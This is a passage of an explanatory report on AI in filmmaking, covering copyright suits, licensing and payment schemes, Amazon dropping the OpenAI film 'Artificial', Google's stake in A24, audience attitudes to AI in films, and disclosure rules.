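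The next important ruling may come from New York, where authors and publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Judge Sidney Stein is considering whether to decide the fair-use question without a trial and has accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). OpenAI has cited 20 briefs in its favour, including the US government's, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). The case is about text, and a ruling wouldn't bind the Californian court hearing the Midjourney suit, though that court would certainly read it.

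In November an adviser to the European Union's highest court said Gemini may infringe publishers' copyright when its output reproduces recognisable parts of their articles, according to Slashdot's *EU Court Advisor Warns Google AI Chatbot May Breach Copyright Rules* (2026). The court doesn't have to follow the advice.

Google's legal position looks better on training than on output, but *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) notes that the law was still unsettled in the US in early November. A win on fair use would mean that Google hadn't needed filmmakers' permission, but it wouldn't show that they had consented.

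### Licences, opt-outs and payment

Licences are the most direct remedy, and Google has reportedly sought them from the largest studios. Sag told Fortune that nobody could license enough text for a large language model, but that a developer with the right partners could build a video model entirely from licensed data. Four companies distribute most of Hollywood's major films, which makes this practical.

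The music industry is further along in licensing work for AI training. Warner, Universal and Sony have each licensed their music to the start-up Klay to train its models, according to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026). But a licence from a film studio doesn't necessarily give actors or crew any say or any money.

Opt-outs burden developers less and leave most of the work to artists. Google's Google-Extended setting lets website owners stop Google from using their crawled pages to train the Gemini models behind its apps and business platform. A filmmaker can use it on their own site, but not on a fan's site that hosts the same trailer. It doesn't cover YouTube uploads either, and opting out now can't undo an existing model's training on a film.

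A payment pool would give a share of AI revenue to everyone whose work a developer used. YouTube already pays millions of creators, so Google could run one. The difficulty is the number of people who would share it. If Google put $100 million a year into a pool for the hypothetical 1% of YouTube, it would pay

$$\frac{\$100\text{ million}}{2{,}300\text{ million minutes}}\approx \$0.043$$

per minute. Someone with 1,000 minutes of video would get $43 a year, and a 100-minute film would earn about $4. No studio would accept that, so the pool would have to pay more for footage that improved the model more, which is hard to measure.

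Adobe's Firefly video model is a working example of the last remedy, a model trained only on material the developer has the right to use. Adobe says it trained Firefly on licensed content, such as its stock library, and on works that are out of copyright. It also pays stock contributors bonuses, which function as a small payment pool.

But Adobe relied on its existing contract with those contributors and didn't let them opt out, so even Firefly's licence fell short of what many artists mean by consent. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5% of the pictures used to train Firefly's image model were AI-generated, some by Midjourney.

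Adobe's video model was also limited when it launched in February 2025, producing only five-second clips in ordinary high definition. Stock footage has plenty of skylines and office meetings, but few of the long scenes a film director would need most, in which the same characters talk, argue and change. Adobe also offers Google's Omni in Firefly, which suggests that some customers want results Adobe's licensed model can't give them.

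## Whether technology owners influence which films are released

A technology company that owns a studio can stop a film that would embarrass one of its business partners. Amazon may have done this in June 2026, when its studio dropped *Artificial*, Luca Guadagnino's nearly finished film about OpenAI. Less than four months earlier, Amazon had announced an investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Amazon denies that the film's subject influenced the decision, and the evidence that it did is circumstantial. Google has much less power over A24 than Amazon has over its own studio, but A24 could still avoid certain subjects to keep Google happy.

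### How Amazon came to drop *Artificial*

*Artificial* covers five days in November 2023 when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back after the staff revolted. Andrew Garfield plays Altman. According to *‘Artificial': Luca Guadagnino’s OpenAI Movie Struggled to Find a Studio* (Ruimy, 2025), Warner Bros. and Paramount had both turned down Simon Rich's script. Amazon MGM wanted it, and by June 2025 was reportedly rushing the $40 million film into production (Fortune, 2025).

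Guadagnino filmed from late July to October. In November OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract to rent computing power from Amazon, and on 27 February 2026 Amazon announced its investment in OpenAI. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Amazon committed $15 billion at first and up to $35 billion more, subject to conditions the companies didn't specify, so the widely quoted $50 billion is a maximum.

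Amazon still planned to release the film after that. In May it reportedly delayed the release from autumn to early 2027 to avoid competing with a sequel to *The Social Network* (Ruimy, 2026, *Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificial’ Delayed to 2027*). On 18 June, the news site Puck reported that Amazon MGM had dropped *Artificial*. Mike Hopkins, who runs Prime Video and Amazon MGM, reportedly made the decision after watching the film.

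Netflix, Focus Features, A24 and Warner's Clockwork division all saw *Artificial* and passed. The distributor Mubi came close to buying it, then lowered its bid. On 30 June Neon announced that it had bought the film after a bidding process, according to Coyle (2026), in *OpenAI film ‘Artificial,’ dropped by Amazon, finds a new home with Neon*. Neon is a small company, but its films have won the top prize at Cannes seven times in a row, according to its announcement in Celluloid Junkie.

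Reports conflict on how much Neon paid for *Artificial*. Dark Horizons' *NEON Acquires Guadagnino's AI-Themed "Artificial"* reported that Neon offered more than $20 million. A week later, the site's *More Details On NEON's "Artificial" Deal* cited a Page Six claim that Neon had paid nothing upfront, which another source disputed. Neon also expected to spend about $20 million on marketing and distribution, so someone may have confused that sum with the price.

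*Artificial* premiered at the New York Film Festival on 5 October and opens in American cinemas on 25 December, according to Screen Daily. Most of the early reviews are good. Cheshire (2026), in *NYFF 2026*, called it "Brilliant. And scary". mxdwn Movies' *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Praised For Its Nuanced, Unflattering Portrayal Of Sam Altman* (2026) describes a warm response to the premiere. Duffy (2026), in *Film Review*, considered it an Oscar contender but said it left "a sour taste".

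### The case that Amazon was protecting OpenAI

Amazon had seen every version of the film's script, even before Guadagnino joined, according to Engadget's *Amazon won't release Sam Altman biopic focused on OpenAI's 2023 leadership crisis*. Test audiences reportedly liked the film. The biggest known change between Amazon's approval of the film and its withdrawal was that OpenAI had become a huge customer and investment for Amazon.

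OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which could make Amazon's stake much more valuable. TheWrap's *Amazon MGM Dumps a Sam Altman Biopic* argues that neither company could afford the bad publicity so close to the sale. The film's budget was tiny compared with even the first part of Amazon's investment:

$$\frac{\$40\text{ million}}{\$15{,}000\text{ million}}\approx 0.27\%.$$

If Amazon expected the film to lower the value of that $15 billion by more than about a quarter of 1%, scrapping the film would have been cheaper.

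Amazon let another distributor have *Artificial*, which will now reach cinemas earlier than Amazon had planned and with far more publicity. That was a poor way to protect OpenAI from the film, but it meant Amazon would not be the company that released it, which may have been enough to stay on good terms with Altman.

Amazon could also have released *Artificial* cheaply on Prime Video, without most of the marketing, unless its contract with Guadagnino ruled that out. One executive who saw the film called it more of a streaming film than a cinema film, according to Vulture, as cited by Dark Horizons. A streaming release would not have depended on ticket sales, so Amazon's decision against it is hard to explain on commercial grounds alone.

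The *Washington Times* repeats *Variety*'s report that Altman attended Jeff Bezos's wedding. This adds little, because Amazon already had a $50 billion financial interest in keeping Altman happy.

### Amazon's explanation, and some others

Amazon said *Artificial* would "be better served if it were released by a different studio", but didn't say why. It denied that the film's subject or tone influenced the decision, TheWrap reports. Unnamed sources told Page Six that the decision was a "question of taste" and that some people at the studio disliked the film (Ruimy, 2026, *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Drew Mixed Reactions Following Secret Buyer Screenings*).

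Puck's sources said the finished film was darker than executives had expected, according to ComingSoon's *Netflix, A24 Pass on Andrew Garfield’s Sam Altman Movie After Amazon*. That would explain why Amazon changed its mind so late, despite having read the script. But it fits poorly with the denial that tone mattered, and a darker portrait of Altman would also be more awkward for a business partner.

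There is a reasonable commercial case for dropping the film. It reportedly went over budget and needed extensive reshoots. Guadagnino's previous film for Amazon, *After the Hunt*, met with derisive reviews, as World of Reel recalls, and took less than $10 million worldwide. By June Amazon had already spent the $40 million, so the sensible question was whether a release would earn back the further $20 million or so needed for marketing. If cinemas keep half of ticket sales, the film would have to take

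$$\frac{\$20\text{ million}}{0.5}=\$40\text{ million}$$

in cinemas to cover that, before counting any value to Prime Video. Hopkins could have doubted that it would, without thinking about OpenAI at all.

Studios with no such conflict also drop good films. Universal dropped the horror film *The Substance* before its premiere at Cannes. Mubi released it, and it grossed $77.3 million and was nominated for the Best Picture Oscar.

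A leading agent told TheWrap that the script of *Artificial* was a "who cares" slog, but that the OpenAI investment had undoubtedly influenced Amazon's decision. Both could be true. The most likely explanation seems to be that Amazon didn't like the film, which made it much easier to give up for a partner's sake.

Three kinds of evidence could decide the matter:

- **Messages.** Emails might show whether Hopkins discussed the film with OpenAI, or with the people at Amazon who manage that relationship, before he dropped it.
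- **Forecasts.** If Amazon's sales estimates collapsed between May and June, the commercial explanation becomes much stronger. If they stayed about the same, it becomes weaker.
- **Contracts.** Amazon may have promised not to damage OpenAI's reputation, and the promise might cover its studio.

None of this is public. Good reviews can't settle the question either, since Hopkins could have disliked a good film.

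### Other cases

Apple has a longer record of such disputes than Amazon. It ended *The Problem with Jon Stewart* before a third season after executives grew uncomfortable with Stewart's approach to subjects including China and AI, according to TheWrap. Apple makes most of its phones in China and sells AI products. In April 2024 Stewart said publicly that Apple had asked him not to interview Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law. His account is better evidence than anything in the *Artificial* case because he is a named source who was directly involved.

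In December 2020 *The New York Times* reported that Apple had also cancelled a series in development about Gawker, a gossip site that had written about the sexuality of Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. Cook reportedly objected after learning of the series. If so, his objection was enough to stop it, even though Apple had no business partner to protect.

Owners can also favour a film. Amazon reportedly spent $75 million on a documentary about Melania Trump. TheWrap cites the spending as a sign that Amazon will compromise in Hollywood when it has something to gain.

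Studios still make films critical of technology companies, most easily when the studio's owner has less to lose. Sony made *The Social Reckoning*, Aaron Sorkin's follow-up to his film about Facebook, and scheduled it for release in October 2026. Amazon has released several seasons of *The Boys*, a harsh satire of an all-powerful corporation, but that corporation is fictional and not an Amazon cloud customer.

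Guadagnino told Italian television that a technology oligarchy "exercises truly radical control", according to TheWrap's *Luca Guadagnino Speaks Out on ‘Artificial’ Fallout*. In the same interview, he compared his film's treatment to that of *The Reagans*, a mini-series that the broadcaster CBS dropped in 2003 after conservatives protested (Dark Horizons' *Guadagnino Not Surprised By “Artificial” Dump*). The cable channel Showtime showed it instead. So media companies were giving in to pressure before Big Tech owned any studios. Amazon has more reasons to give in, because it sells to many of the companies and governments that a film might criticise.

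### What owners, investors, suppliers and platforms can do

A company's power over a film depends on its position:

| Position | What it can do about a film it dislikes | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Full owner | Reject the script, demand changes, sell the film or shelve it | Directors may take their next film elsewhere |
| Minority investor | Vote its shares, use any special rights in its contract, or refuse to invest again | Larger shareholders can outvote it |
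| Tool supplier | Block certain requests, raise prices or withdraw the tool | Filmmakers can use another tool, or none |
| Distribution platform | Refuse the film or its trailer, or recommend them less | Cinemas and other platforms can still show them |

A full owner has far more power over a film's release than other parties do. In 2022 Warner Bros. Discovery shelved the nearly finished *Batgirl* and took a tax write-off, and the public has never seen the film. Amazon could presumably have done the same to *Artificial*. Directors can retaliate only later, by taking projects elsewhere. A top manager told TheWrap that dropping the film would make people "think twice" about bringing projects to Amazon MGM.

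A minority investor usually has to persuade the people who run the studio, but special rights could give it more power. With a board seat, for example, it might hear about a sensitive film and object before the studio had spent much on it, and with a veto over large budgets, it could stop an expensive one.

Tool suppliers mostly exercise power through general rules. Google showed that it can quickly change what people can make with its models when it blocked Disney's characters in Gemini. A rule against depicting real public figures, even one meant to prevent fraud, would make it harder to produce a satire about Altman with AI, but it would hardly affect a film shot with actors and cameras.

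### What Google could do at A24

Google is a minority investor in A24 and will supply it with tools. Google also owns YouTube, where studios post their trailers. Because YouTube has a huge audience, Google could hurt a film by making its trailer hard to find there, but it already had that power over every studio before it invested in A24.

As an investor, Google probably can't stop an A24 film, unless the unpublished terms give it rights that neither company has mentioned. As a supplier, it could withdraw DeepMind's help, but A24 made films without that help until 2026. Google could learn about an unannounced film through the storyboard tool if the tool runs on Google's computers and the contract lets Google's staff look at the material. A24 directors planning a film about Google would have good reason to ask about this access before using the tool.

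A24's decision not to buy *Artificial* is weak evidence of Google's influence. On 23 June, one day after Google and A24 announced their deal, Ruimy listed A24 among the companies that had passed on the film. But Netflix and Focus had also passed, and Google's investment in A24 can't explain their decisions. Buyers had mixed opinions of the film, and some may have thought it cost too much to release. Google also competes with OpenAI, so it had no obvious reason to protect Altman from an unflattering film and might even have welcomed one.

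Thrive Capital would be more likely to have intervened, because it had a motive. It led A24's 2024 funding round and is one of OpenAI's biggest investors, as ComingSoon notes. But its stake in A24 is probably also small, and nobody has reported that it intervened.

A proposed film about Elon Musk might provide a better test of Google's influence. Darren Aronofsky has been developing it at A24, and its future is uncertain, according to Film Stories' *Neon didn’t have to pay a penny for the OpenAI drama*. Google has some reason to care about the film, since it bought shares in Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in 2015, and its AI lab DeepMind has worked with Aronofsky's company. A harsh portrait of Musk released by A24 would be modest evidence of the studio's independence, but it would mean very little if the film never appeared, because most films in development never get made.

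The more likely danger is that A24 turns down a script before anyone at Google hears of it. WIRED mentions growing fears of this kind of chilling effect. An agent quoted by Film Stories compared studios' nervousness about technology companies to their earlier fear of offending China. In 2011, for example, MGM digitally changed the invaders in its remake of *Red Dawn* from Chinese to North Korean. MGM had no Chinese owner, but it wanted access to Chinese cinemas.

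A24 now has a similar, if weaker, reason to keep Google happy, because it wants DeepMind's researchers and computing power. If an executive rejects a good script about Google's search business, outsiders will probably never know. A24 would make few films about technology companies anyway, so it could take a decade to notice that some were missing.

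## Whether audiences accept films made with AI

Many people tell pollsters that they don't want AI in films, yet several films that used some AI have drawn large audiences or won Oscars. One reason is that "AI in films" can mean anything from creating an artificial actor to erasing a wire from a shot. Another is that viewers often don't know a film used AI. A24's fans protested as soon as they learned of the Google deal, but no publicly available data show that the protest reduced the studio's ticket sales.

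### The protest against A24

In the week of the announcement, A24 released the trailer for *The Debut*, a musical drama directed by Jesse Eisenberg. WIRED reports that people on X posted tombstones under it, declared the company dead and promised to pirate the film to reduce A24's profits. One post that read "Rest in Peace A24 2012-2026" went viral, according to Dotan.

Users of A24's Reddit forum argued about the deal in a single long thread opened for that purpose. *A24 fans respond to Google's $75 million investment* (Sundberg and Kim, 2026) describes how some fans posted screenshots showing that they had cancelled AAA24, the studio's paid membership. The anger surprised Kim because Disney and Netflix had already made comparable deals, but Kim supposed that A24's keenest fans are also the people most hostile to AI.

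The screenshots show that some members left, but not how many, and A24 doesn't seem to have published its membership numbers. The direct cost is probably small. If 10,000 people cancelled a membership costing $10 a month (both figures are invented), A24 would lose $1.2 million a year, or 1.6% of what Google reportedly invested. Losing people who talk their friends into seeing odd films could cost more. Losses from piracy are even harder to measure, since someone who pirates a film they would never have paid for costs the studio nothing.

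### A24's results since June

A24 has had some successes since the deal. Its film about the chef Anthony Bourdain took $349,000 in limited release in August (Fuster, 2026, *Anthony Bourdain Biopic 'Tony' Headlines a Busy Indie Box Office*). In October, *Street Fighter Easily Won The Weekend Box Office* (Rawden, 2026) called the low-budget *You Can See Everything* another winner for the studio. *'Paper Tiger' Sets Record for James Gray* (Fuster, 2026) reported that *Club Kid* expanded strongly in November.

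These headlines rule out a collapse, but little else. Box-office reporters write more about hits than flops, and A24 also had several failures in the months before the deal. Starner (2026) reviewed *The Debut* warmly in *The Debut Review* on 7 December, but it's too early to tell whether the people who threatened to pirate the film have made any difference.

Even a full list of results would not isolate the effect of the deal, because films vary so much. Suppose researchers compared A24's films from before and after June 2026. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change, at the usual 5% significance level, they would need roughly

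$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

films in each group. Here $\sigma$ measures how widely takings vary and $\delta$ is the size of the change, both on a logarithmic scale. If $\sigma$ is 1.5, a film one standard deviation above average takes about 4.5 times as much as a typical one, which seems reasonable for a studio with both *Backrooms* and *The Death of Robin Hood*. A boycott that cut sales by 10% would make $\delta$ about 0.105, so

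$$n\approx\frac{15.7\times 2.25}{0.105^2}\approx 3{,}200.$$

At 20 films a year, A24 would need 160 years to release that many. If the boycott halved sales, about 75 films would be enough, or nearly four years' worth. Good forecasts for each film would reduce these numbers a lot, as would a comparison with a similar company such as Neon, which had no Google deal. But the success of *Backrooms* probably attracted new customers to A24 while the deal put some off, and the two effects would be hard to separate.

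A fall in sales also wouldn't show that audiences reject films made with AI. A24 hasn't identified any release made with DeepMind's tools, so a boycott would reflect anger at the company.

### What people tell pollsters

According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, a YouGov poll found audiences far less willing to accept AI that replaces actors and other creative workers, such as by generating new characters and footage, than AI used in other ways.

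People object most to artificial performers. YouGov (2025) asked 5,382 British adults in October 2025 whether an AI-generated actor in a live-action film would make them more or less likely to watch it. If the published percentages follow YouGov's usual order of answers, 60% were less likely, 5% more likely and 21% indifferent. *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays*, from the research firm Luminate, reports that American consumers asked a similar question were most uncomfortable when AI replaced actors with digital replicas or wholly synthetic performers.

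In an earlier Luminate report, 30% of film and television consumers were uncomfortable with AI illustrations in animation, compared with 46% for AI copies of living or dead actors (Advanced Television's *30% of consumers uncomfortable with GenAI in animation* (2025)). Illustrators could lose work because fewer viewers object to AI illustrations.

Luminate's newer survey, published in July 2026, found Americans "more wary than willing" overall. Age made a large difference, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US consumers are 'more wary than willing' to engage with AI*. Luminate calculated net interest, the share of people AI made more interested minus the share it made less interested. Net interest was positive for every medium among teenagers aged 13 to 17, and most negative among people over 55.

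Surprisingly, for films and series with AI-written scripts, the score among 18- to 24-year-olds was 58 points below the teenagers'. That's bad news for A24, whose audience is young. The teenagers might be better news for the studio in a few years, unless they change their minds as they grow up and start worrying about jobs.

Storyboards are hard to poll about because most people have never seen one from a film they watched. Altered dialogue is also hard to poll about because a question about "changing dialogue with AI" would cover both a corrected vowel and a new sentence in the actor's voice, and someone might accept the first but object to the second.

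None of these surveys tests what people do when they know that a film they otherwise like was made with AI. A better test would show the same film to two randomly chosen groups, tell only one group how the filmmakers used AI, and compare what each group would pay to see the director's next film. A studio could run this cheaply at an ordinary test screening, and some may already have done so without publishing the results.

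### What people have paid to see

Films with some AI in them have done very well and very badly:

| Film | Use of AI | Approximate cinema takings | Did viewers know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2022) | Help with some visual effects | $140 million worldwide | Few did |
| *Late Night with the Devil* (2024 release) | Three still pictures | $10 million in North America | Yes, from around its release |
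| *Alien: Romulus* (2024) | A dead actor's face and voice | $350 million worldwide | Many learned in the cinema |
| *Here* (2024) | Younger faces for its stars | $16 million worldwide | Yes, the publicity featured it |
| *The Brutalist* (2024) | Corrected Hungarian pronunciation | $50 million worldwide | Only after its US release |

*Alien: Romulus* is the hardest film to reconcile with the surveys. It recreated the likeness of the actor Ian Holm, who died in 2020, using AI and a mechanical puppet, with his family's approval. Many reviewers disliked the result, but the film was a hit. *Here* failed, although it used AI on living actors who had agreed to it, which ought to be less objectionable. Viewers seem to have cared far more about whether they wanted to see an *Alien* film than about the use of AI.

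*Late Night with the Devil* comes closest to a test of whether audiences accept the open use of AI. Its three AI-generated images provoked an immediate protest, but The Daily Wire notes that the low-budget film still did better than expected. The protest may have kept some people away and made others aware of the film.

A24 released *The Brutalist* and *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. Filmmakers who worked on them have acknowledged that AI saved time and money, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. *The Brutalist* won three Oscars despite the argument over its use of AI. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* came out in 2022, before ChatGPT's release and the Hollywood strikes, when AI was a much less sensitive subject.

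These examples suggest that limited use of AI doesn't make a film fail if people already want to see it. They don't show that the surveys are wrong, because people who dislike digital actors can buy a ticket for other reasons without changing their minds. A film could also lose a tenth of its audience over AI without anyone outside the studio noticing.

Streaming gives even less information about whether audiences accept AI. Netflix used generative AI to show a building collapsing in *The Eternaut*, an Argentine science-fiction series, and AI enhanced 17 minutes of its documentary series *The American Experiment*, according to The Economist's *Hollywood is entering its AI era*. But subscribers pay for Netflix as a whole, so a person who dislikes one series for its AI will usually watch something else rather than cancel.

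### Films made almost entirely with AI

*Critterz* was supposed to be the first big test of a film made largely with AI. The animated feature, originally a showcase for OpenAI's tools, has a budget of less than $30 million, according to TheWrap. It missed its planned premiere at Cannes in May 2026 because OpenAI had shut down Sora. Its producers then needed another AI partner and a distributor, and hoped to release it in early 2027 (Bloomberg's *AI Film ‘Critterz’ Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI* (2026)).

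*Critterz* could succeed even if most people refuse to see it. If cinemas keep half of ticket sales, it must take $60 million to recover a $30 million budget, before marketing. At $12 a ticket, that means

$$\frac{\$60\text{ million}}{\$12}=5\text{ million tickets}.$$

That is just under 2% of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States, not counting children or anyone abroad. But most people who tolerate AI will never buy a ticket for *Critterz*.

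The Tribeca festival showed its first AI feature in June (Boykey Sidley, 2026, *Crossed Wires*). The AI company Higgsfield made another, *Hell Grind*, and is now giving away the prompts behind it through an online academy (Patton, 2026, *The Company Behind AI Film 'Hell Grind'*). The giveaway is a sensible way to advertise software, and it suggests that Higgsfield expects to earn more from people who want to make AI films than from people who want to watch them.

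According to The Week's summary, Charles Pulliam-Moore claims that AI on its own hasn't produced anything "people would pay to see". If "on its own" means without any human involvement, this is almost impossible to disprove, because people chose the prompts for *Hell Grind* and *Critterz* has human writers and voice actors. If it means that AI generated nearly all the images, the claim can be tested, and it has held up so far for feature films. Festival audiences have bought tickets, but partly out of curiosity, and no such film is known to have become a hit in ordinary cinemas.

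The most likely exception is the Chinese micro-drama, a serial in very short episodes for phones. The Economist reports that producers increasingly use AI in place of actors, and many of these serials charge viewers to find out what happens next. Pulliam-Moore was writing about festival films and might not count them. But their paying audience doesn't expect much from the acting or the sets, and serials made with AI may succeed with that audience long before anyone uses AI to make a two-hour film worth going out to see.

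### Why studios keep quiet about AI

In Deadline, Jake Kanter compares AI to cosmetic surgery, which everybody in Hollywood knows about but few admit to. He says studios quietly use AI to smooth rough edges and alter dialogue. The Week reports that producers are "terrified of audience and industry backlash".

Other reporting supports Kanter. The *Los Angeles Times* examined hundreds of studio job advertisements in late June and found that more than one in ten probably involved AI, though none was for writing scripts or creating AI actors. Companies feared a reaction from unions as well as consumers, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Hollywood Fights AI In Public While Quietly Building It Into Movies*. Vanity Fair's *The Elephant in the Room* (2025) reported that some directors and producers privately favoured AI but dreaded being called traitors.

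The fear isn't only about money. The director of *Punky Duck*, the Amazon series, gave it up after receiving death threats, The Economist reports.

A studio's decision to hide AI depends partly on the odds of getting caught. If, for example, admitting to AI would cost a film $1 million in sales and a scandal over hiding it would cost $3 million, hiding it would cost less on average as long as the chance of discovery was below one in three. Viewers are much more likely to notice a face that changes in the middle of a scene than a removed wire. So studios can most safely hide the uses that viewers mind least, and the public mostly hears about the ones that look bad.

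David Fincher's Netflix film *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth* shows how viewers might spot AI in a film. *David Fincher's New Movie Is Apparently Stuffed With AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that after early screenings in November 2026, the filmmaker and critic Patrick Tomasso complained of changing faces, odd physics and AI-generated signs, fire and traffic. Tomasso also saw AI in the trailer, where two people ride a wagon backwards, apparently holding the reins of horses behind them. Fincher had reportedly used InterPositive's tools, but viewers can't reliably tell an AI error from a clumsy effect made without AI. In YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025), a poll of adult US citizens, only 41% thought they could recognise an AI-generated character in a live-action film.

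This uncertainty is one of the better arguments for disclosure. When studios say nothing, viewers start to suspect even directors who used no AI. The makers of A24's *Heretic* (2024) dealt with this by stating in the credits that they had used no generative AI. Disclosure would also let people avoid films that use AI in ways they object to, and help performers find out whether a studio had altered their work.

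Kanter thinks that if AI helps people make better films, audiences should learn how. The research firm NRG predicted that studios that clearly explained their use of AI would have an advantage in 2026, according to TheWrap. There isn't much sign of that advantage yet, and the first studio to explain its use takes most of the risk.

A short credit describing what the AI did would be better than a simple "made with AI" label. Netflix might have to put that label on hundreds of titles a year, and it would apply equally to a cleaned-up background and an AI-generated star. A specific credit would match the distinctions people make in surveys, and producers who use AI for harmless effects would have less reason to hide it.

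### The Academy's rules and labelling laws

The Academy allows AI in films that compete for Oscars. Its rules for the 2027 ceremony require that humans performed any nominated role, with their consent, and wrote any nominated screenplay. Otherwise the use of AI neither helps nor harms a film's chances, though voters should consider how far people were responsible for the creative work. The Academy can ask filmmakers for details but doesn't require them to tell the public.

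A24's storyboard tool would therefore not disqualify a film. If the tool also rewrote scenes and the new text ended up in the script, the writers might have to explain how they used it.

The strictest labelling law that clearly covers films is the European Union's AI Act, which since August 2026 has required people who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose it. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered material that resembles real people, places, objects or events and could pass as authentic. That probably includes a convincing copy of a dead actor but not an AI-generated dragon. The makers of obviously artistic or fictional works only have to disclose that the work contains deepfakes, in a way that doesn't spoil the viewing, so a line in the credits may be enough.

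American law requires less disclosure. No federal law requires a label on films that use AI. New York has required advertisements to disclose synthetic performers since June 2026, but it exempts advertisements for films if the performer appears in the same way in the film. A studio could therefore cast an AI actor in the lead and show it in a trailer in New York without disclosing that it is synthetic.
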